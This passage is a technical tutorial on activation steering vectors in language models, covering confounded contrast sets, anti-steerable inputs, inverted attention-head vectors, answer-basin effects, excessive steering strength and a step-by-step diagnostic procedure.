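The most direct test of a vector that may contain question type is to steer the model on open-ended and factual questions and report each result separately, because a single average can hide a failure. In the worked example, the vector from the 80/20 set, at length one, moves activations 0.49 along quality and 0.87 along question type. If moving one unit along question type lowers the quality of factual answers by 0.5 and raises that of open-ended ones by 0.3, steering improves open-ended answers by 0.75 and factual ones by only 0.05. On a test set with 80% open-ended questions, the average improvement is 0.61, which looks like a success.

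In the over-refusal results for Llama 3.1 8B, the difference-of-means vector raised correct behaviour on harmless requests by 8 points and lowered it on harmful ones by 4. An equal average of the two would give a gain of 2 points and hide the loss on harmful requests.

Results for each question type should include the score before steering and the change, because a model that already answers 95% of factual questions correctly has little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse. It helps to include questions that the model already answers well. The cross-rule transfer test on the entailment task relied on such questions.

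Detecting a difference between the two types takes four times as many questions as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the measured change for each type has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the two changes has variance $\sigma^2/2$ and their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the standard error of the difference is twice as large. With a few dozen questions of each type, a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the vector affects both types equally.

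A vector can pass this test and still encode question type. Moving along question type might happen to improve both kinds of answer equally, for example by making the model write more, and only ratings of other properties could show why.

### Comparing methods at an equal change in output

A corrected vector often has a different length from the original, and some methods act at several layers at once, so the same steering strength can have a small effect with one method and a large one with another. Scaling all vectors to the same length doesn't solve this, because models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

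Gao and colleagues measured how far steering shifted the model's probabilities for the answer options, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The full steering vector gave a shift of 0.110, while random vectors about 92% as long, drawn outside the directions that affect the letters, gave 0.0017. A higher target score than these random vectors would have shown little, because they barely changed the answers.

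A fairer comparison used random vectors drawn from within the letter-sensitive directions, each as long as the part of the steering vector that lies there. These shifted the probabilities almost as much as the steering vector did (0.091 against 0.103), but their letter effect was 0.009, against 0.207 for the steering vector. So the steering vector's effect came from its particular direction rather than the size of the disturbance, but that direction still mostly represented a letter.

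To compare two methods, the researcher can raise the strength of each until it changes the model's output by the same amount, then compare target scores and side effects at that point. A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unsteered probabilities $P$ and the steered ones $Q$ for the next token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

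The disturbance a vector causes is best measured on ordinary text unrelated to the target. A successful vector has to change the output on the target questions, so matching vectors by the change there would penalise methods that work. Sadeghi and Becker matched their random vectors by the disturbance to unrelated text.

When choosing a layer and direction, Siu and colleagues discarded settings that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by a divergence of more than 0.1. Without this cap, steering was at least as effective on harmful requests and made-up answers, but the side effects often more than doubled. If one method is tuned under such a cap and another isn't, a comparison between them mostly reflects the cap.

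Methods under the same divergence cap can still have different divergences, so plotting each method's target score against its divergence at several steering strengths is more informative. Divergence measured at one token misses changes that build up later in a long answer, so researchers who steer free text should measure it across the whole answer.

No single test covers every confound, but they fail in different places:

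| Test | Confound it exposes | Confound it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | A gain that any push of that length would produce | Anything that differs consistently between the two sets, including question type |
| Different answer encodings | The letter, symbol or row of the answer | Question type, and any failure to carry over to free text |
| Construct and discriminant checks | Another rated behaviour that changes nearly as much as the target | Behaviours that nobody rates, and moderate mixtures that stay under the ratio |
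| Specificity | Overlap with a related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests | Overlap that appears only on inputs outside the test |
| Both question types, reported separately | Question type, when it affects the two kinds of answer differently | A confound that raises the score equally on both |
| Equal change in output | A gain that comes from pushing harder | What the change consists of |

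## Finding out why a vector is weak or works backwards

A vector may fail these tests because its contrast set is confounded. It may also fail because the model does not represent the behaviour as a single direction, the vector strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, or the steering strength is too high. Rebuilding the contrast set helps with only some of these problems, so it is worth finding the cause first.

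A vector can have a low average effect because it pushes every input slightly towards the target, or because it pushes some inputs strongly towards the target and others strongly away from it. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the effect on each input.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Daniel Tan, David Chanin and colleagues measured the effect of steering on each input in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), when most studies reported only averages. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the target answer's at each strength and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is how much one unit of steering raises this difference, and an input with a negative slope is called anti-steerable.

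In several data sets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Behaviours that steered well usually had slopes spread widely around one value. Behaviours that steered badly more often had slopes in two clusters, and in some data sets one of the clusters was below zero.

If a vector lowers the target's score on about half of the inputs, that share is ambiguous on its own, because a random vector unrelated to the behaviour would do the same. Comparing the slopes with those of random vectors of the same length can show whether they are large in both directions or all close to zero.

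Two clusters suggest that a property with two values separates the inputs. Tan and colleagues found two such properties in the question format. One was whether the target answer was option A or B, and the other, in data sets with yes-or-no answers, was whether it was "Yes" or "No". Models were easier to steer on a set of corrigibility questions when the target was B, and on a set about self-awareness when it was A. They were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These properties explained much of the variation between inputs in some data sets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

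This differs from a model's ordinary preference for a letter. If a model always favours A by the same amount, that preference changes its unsteered scores but not the slopes, so correcting the scores for it doesn't help. But if one unit of steering raises the target's score by 1.3 when the target is A and lowers it by 0.3 when the target is B, the average effect is 0.5. That looks like a modest success, even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable.

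The contrast sets had equal numbers of A and B answers, and of "Yes" and "No" answers, so an imbalance in either can't have caused the failures. The study links the failures to the format of the test questions and doesn't trace them to a difference between the positive and negative sets. The later layers may respond differently to the same vector depending on which option contains the target.

The behaviours that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so something about the data sets does matter. But each behaviour had only one data set, so we can't tell whether the examples or the behaviours themselves make steering hard. The choice of layer doesn't explain the failures, since a new search on the worst data sets found the same best layer for almost all of them.

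A vector can also become weak when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues built vectors under one system prompt or user instruction and tested them under another. Vectors that worked well in their original setting mostly still worked in the new one, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, although this relation was weak. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

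### When the pairs don't share a direction

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the activations of the contrast pairs. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 data sets of the same kind, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it.

The first experiment varied the prompts used to build the vectors. Each prompt included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or some combination of these, which gave seven prompt types. All seven raised the target's score on average, and none was clearly best. Depending on the prompt type, steering moved 29% to 43% of the test questions the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between data sets, and on the six data sets where steering worked worst, some prompt types had a negative average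 effect.

Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The prompt format changed a vector's direction considerably but had little effect on how well it worked, so rewriting a weak vector's prompts in another of these formats is unlikely to help.

Two measurements of the contrast pairs did predict how well steering worked. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. The other is the discriminability index,

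$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average projections of the positive and negative activations onto the vector, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Data sets with higher agreement or a higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable examples. In the thesis that extends this work, Braun found that $d'$ correlated with other measures of separation, and that separation along directions found by two kinds of linear classifier also predicted steering success.

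Low agreement between pairs is a different problem from having too few pairs. Braun built vectors from random subsets of 500 pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. With 150 pairs, the cosine was above 0.95 for most data sets, though this is slightly inflated because the full set included each subset. A vector can be this stable even when agreement is low. If each pair's difference were a shared vector plus independent noise, and had a cosine of only 0.2 with the shared vector, the average of 250 differences would still have a cosine of about 0.95 with it. More pairs would make the average more precise, but each pair's difference would still point mostly in another direction.

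Braun concludes that steering fails when a single fixed direction is too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour. In a separate study, Braun and colleagues also mention that a consistent direction may exist but the examples may fail to bring it out. Neither study varies the mix of questions or answers to test which explanation is right, so neither traces the failures to a confound. Each study covers only one model and only multiple-choice questions.

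A high score on these measures doesn't show that a contrast set is free of confounds either. Suppose the target property contributes 1 unit to each pair's difference and the answer letter contributes 2 units at a right angle to it. If the positive answer is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, the letter cancels in the average and each pair has a cosine of 0.45 with the vector. If the positive answer is always A, every pair has a cosine of exactly 1, although the vector mostly represents the letter. So balancing a confound lowers directional agreement, even though it removes the confound from the vector.

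Discriminability has the same weakness. With noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, the earlier 90/10 example gives $d' = 2.7$, while a balanced set gives $d' = 2.0$.

### Well-separated vectors that work backwards

Inverted vectors separate the positive and negative examples well but, on average, push behaviour away from the target. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports them in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The paper tests each model on corrigibility, wealth-seeking, a preference for immediate rewards, refusal and truthfulness, for 15 combinations of model and concept.

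They worked with the outputs of individual attention heads, as Li and colleagues did for truthfulness, rather than the residual stream. For each combination, they took every head whose difference of means scored a positive validation example above a negative one with a probability of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness. They steered each head separately at more than 40 strengths from −200 to 200, discarded the strengths that damaged the answers, and looked for heads where the target's score fell steadily as the strength rose.

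The three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones from each combination, 45 of each kind in total, were measured again on separate test questions. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen separated the examples with a probability of 0.97. Yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell with each increase in steering strength, and the highest score at a negative strength was 0.5 above the lowest at a positive one.

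Because the team selected the same number of vectors from every combination, the figure of 45 shows that inverted vectors occur in all 15 combinations but not how common they are. The result doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, because good separation can predict steering success across data sets at one point in the residual stream even if some attention heads are exceptions.

#### Measuring the effect on later heads

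Finding inverted vectors by generating and scoring text takes a lot of computing time, so Torop and colleagues devised a measure that needs only forward passes. They steer one head and observe the later heads that also separate the examples well. Write $h$ for a later head's output at the last token of the question, $h_\lambda$ for the same output when the first head is steered at strength $\lambda$, and $\mu$ for the later head's own difference of means. The response is

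$$\kappa_\lambda = \frac{\text{average of } (h_\lambda - h)\cdot\mu}{\text{standard deviation of } h\cdot\mu}.$$

A positive value at a positive strength means the later head moved towards its own positive examples. The team computes $\kappa_\lambda$ at several strengths, takes the slope, and averages it over the later heads. In Gemma this took about 3 seconds per strength, while generating free text took almost 3 minutes.

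The average slope was mostly negative for inverted vectors and positive for regular ones. The probability that a regular vector scored higher than an inverted one was 0.91. Classifying the vectors by the sign of the slope was right 81% of the time, misclassifying about 17 of the 90. When the team kept only the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, the probability rose from 0.91 to 0.99. Most heads in a model would probably be weaker and harder to classify than these.

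Torop and colleagues then used the measure to improve Inference-Time Intervention, which steers many heads at once with the same sign. They reversed the vector for each head with a negative slope and left the others alone. They ran 30 experiments on free text, one to strengthen and one to weaken each concept in each model. The modified method did better than the original in 27 of them, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

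For truthfulness in Gemma, the unsteered model scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the aim was to make the model more truthful, the original method left the score at 0.71 and the corrected one raised it to 0.82. When the aim was to make it less truthful, the original method raised the score to 0.75 and the corrected one lowered it to 0.65. The rise to 0.75 could be chance. But the original method also did best on the validation questions at a strength of 0.25, the lowest allowed, while the corrected one used a strength of 8 on half as many heads. We'd expect this if some heads had been working against the others.

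#### What the inversion comes from

Torop and colleagues don't trace the inversion to the contrast set. They say the response of later heads correlates with the inversion and helps diagnose it, but doesn't explain it. They also didn't rebuild an inverted vector from different examples to see whether it changed sign.

The contrast set can't fully explain why some heads are inverted, because regular heads in the same combination used the same examples. It could still contribute if one head mostly carries the target property and another mostly carries a confound. The same imbalance in the examples could then invert the vector in the second head only.

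The negative response in later heads suggests a different cause from an imbalance of question type, which can also make a vector work backwards. With such an imbalance, the vector passes on the contrast as intended, but the contrast is mostly question type, and pushing along it harms the behaviour. Later heads whose vectors come from the same confounded set should then move towards their positive examples, giving a positive slope. So when a vector lowers the target's score, a positive response in later heads would point to a confound, and a negative response would point to something in how the later layers process the push. Nobody has tested this with a deliberately confounded set, and it may not hold if the later heads carry different confounds.

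### Why flipping the sign can hide a confound

If a confound caused a vector to work backwards, adding the vector with a negative strength steers the model away from good answers as well as away from the confound. The target score still rises, but only because moving away from the confound helps more than moving away from good answers hurts.

In the 90/10 example, the vector at length one moves activations 0.38 along quality and 0.92 along question type, towards open-ended questions. As before, let a unit along question type lower the quality of factual answers by 0.5 and raise that of open-ended answers by 0.3. The changes in quality are then:

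| Vector, at length one | Factual questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| From the 90/10 set | −0.08 | +0.66 |
| The same vector, reversed | +0.08 | −0.66 |
| From a balanced set | +1.00 | +1.00 |

Reversing the vector turns a small loss on factual questions into a small gain, but the reversed vector still pushes factual answers toward poor ones and seriously damages open-ended answers. A researcher who tests only factual questions may conclude that the sign was the problem. Raising the strength makes the gain larger, which seems to confirm this.

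Before reversing a vector, the researcher should count how often each question type appears on each side of the contrast set, and rebuild the vector from a balanced set if the counts are uneven. If the balanced vector still works backwards, reversing it is more defensible. Choosing the sign from the response of later heads doesn't remove the risk of confounding, because their vectors come from the same examples.

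### Strengthening the answer the model already favours

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Manjiang Yu, Hongji Li and colleagues propose a different explanation for vectors that work on some questions and backfire on others. They define an answer's basin as all the texts a model could write that lead to that answer, such as different solutions to a maths problem that arrive at the same number. The basin's mass is the total probability of those texts. They hypothesise that vectors for correctness or safety mostly follow the mass of the answers, and that adding such a vector favours the answer that already has the larger mass.

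A question is aligned if the correct answer has more probability mass than the wrong one, and conflicting if it has less. The team built two vectors for correct minus wrong answers in the base version of Gemma 3 4B, one from BBQ, a test of social bias, and one from SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. They then added each vector to the model's activations on new questions and measured how much the log-probability of each answer changed. The new questions were 100 aligned and 100 conflicting ones from BBQ, and 300 of each from SafetyBench.

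With the same vector and sign, the correct answer gained more on aligned questions and the wrong answer gained more on conflicting ones, in both data sets. A vector like this would raise the average score of a model that is usually right, but any question the model gets wrong could be an anti-steerable example.

The vectors in this test came only from aligned questions, where the correct answer was always the one the model favoured. Correctness and preference were completely confounded, so this contrast set could easily have produced a vector that follows preference. The test varies the questions the vector is applied to, but it doesn't compare vectors built from aligned, conflicting and mixed sets. It therefore doesn't show that the contrast set caused the reversal, though that is the obvious explanation.

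Other experiments in the paper do vary the source examples. Yu and colleagues built one correctness vector from pairs on aligned questions and another from pairs on conflicting questions, and the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional plot. The plot may exaggerate the opposition because it shows the directions in which the pairs vary most. It can therefore leave out a component that both vectors share, which could be correctness itself.

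They also trained linear classifiers on the activations. Classifiers trained on aligned pairs chose the correct answer more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Classifiers trained on conflicting pairs did worse than the baseline in all 12 combinations of four models and three data sets. In Qwen2.5 7B, a classifier trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which of the two had more mass, still chose the correct answer to 78% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 50% for the baseline.

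The effect was weaker when the model reasoned in free text. With Qwen2.5 3B, on 188 maths test questions, a classifier trained on aligned examples picked a correct solution 79% of the time. Training on conflicting examples lowered this to 71% but didn't reverse the result. These experiments come closer to testing the contrast set than the steering experiment does, because they show how the choice of examples affects what a classifier learns.

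Im and Li found the opposite pattern in Llama, where the mean vector overshot on questions for which the model already leaned towards the target answer. The two studies used different models, data and steering strengths, so each could be right for its own setting, and a researcher has to check which pattern applies.

The check is to plot steering's effect on each question against the model's unsteered preference for the target answer. A rising line means steering amplifies what the model already favours, and a falling one suggests it overshoots on questions where the model already prefers the target answer. If the scores come from sampled text, the unsteered preference should be measured on separate samples from those used to calculate the effect. Otherwise, a question that happened to score high without steering will tend to score lower with steering by chance, which looks like overshooting.

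### Too much strength

A vector that works at a moderate strength can appear weak or inverted at a high one if the steering damages the model's output. This damage can be harder to notice in multiple-choice tests than in free text, because a model that always replies "A" still gives a valid answer.

Suppose the target answer is A on half of the questions and the unsteered model chooses the target 70% of the time. If strong steering makes the model answer A to every question, the score falls to 50%. The vector then looks inverted, and splitting the results by letter also suggests a letter bias. The same vector might have raised the score at a lower strength.

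Torop and colleagues guarded against this by discarding any strength at which invalid answers became more frequent or more than 80% of the answers were the same option. In free text, they rejected strengths that damaged more than 5% of the answers. They also gave damaged answers the worst possible score, which matters most when the aim is to suppress a behaviour, because incoherent text rarely shows the behaviour and would otherwise count as a success.

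Plotting the score against steering strength usually shows what went wrong. If the vector is too strong, the score rises at first and then falls as strength increases. If the vector is inverted, the score falls even at small positive strengths and rises at negative ones. If the score falls at both positive and negative strengths, steering is probably damaging the model.

### A diagnostic sequence

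The checks below start with the ones that need no new data.

1. Plot the average score against steering strength at small positive and negative values, together with the share of damaged answers and the share of answers for each option. If the score rises and then falls, lower the strength and repeat the tests that the vector failed.

2. At a strength that leaves the answers intact, calculate the effect on each input for the steering vector and for random vectors of the same length. This separates a vector that does almost nothing from one that has large effects in both directions.

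3. If the effects are large and mixed, compare them across answer letters, option order, "yes" and "no", question types, and questions where the model did or didn't already favour the target. These properties can overlap, so it helps to compare letters within each question type. A split by letter calls for the answer-encoding tests and for vectors averaged over several letter assignments. If the effects split by question type or by the model's preference, the contrast set is suspect.

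4. If the effects are small, measure directional agreement and discriminability on pairs that were not used to build the vector, since almost any difference of means separates its own examples. Also compare vectors from two halves of the data. If the halves disagree, collect more pairs. If they agree with each other but individual pairs point in many directions, the behaviour may need several vectors, another layer or a method that does more than add a constant.

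5. Whatever these measurements show, tabulate the positive and negative sets by question type, label, length and the model's unsteered preference. High agreement is no reason to skip this step, because a confound can cause it. If a property is uneven, build a second vector from balanced cells and compare the two at the same change in output. If the balanced vector works where the original failed, the imbalance is the most likely cause. A smaller random sample of the original set, with the same number of examples as the balanced one, shows how much of the difference comes from sample size.

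6. If a balanced vector separates the examples well and still lowers the target's score, try reversing it. For attention heads, the response of later heads can help to choose the sign, but it is wrong often enough that the final choice should rest on the steered answers. Test the reversed vector on both kinds of question, including questions that the model already answers well.

Sometimes the contrast set has no examples of one combination of question type and answer quality, so a balanced vector isn't available. A reversed vector may still be useful for a narrow task on which it has been tested, but the researcher shouldn't call it a response-quality vector, because the data don't show that it is one.
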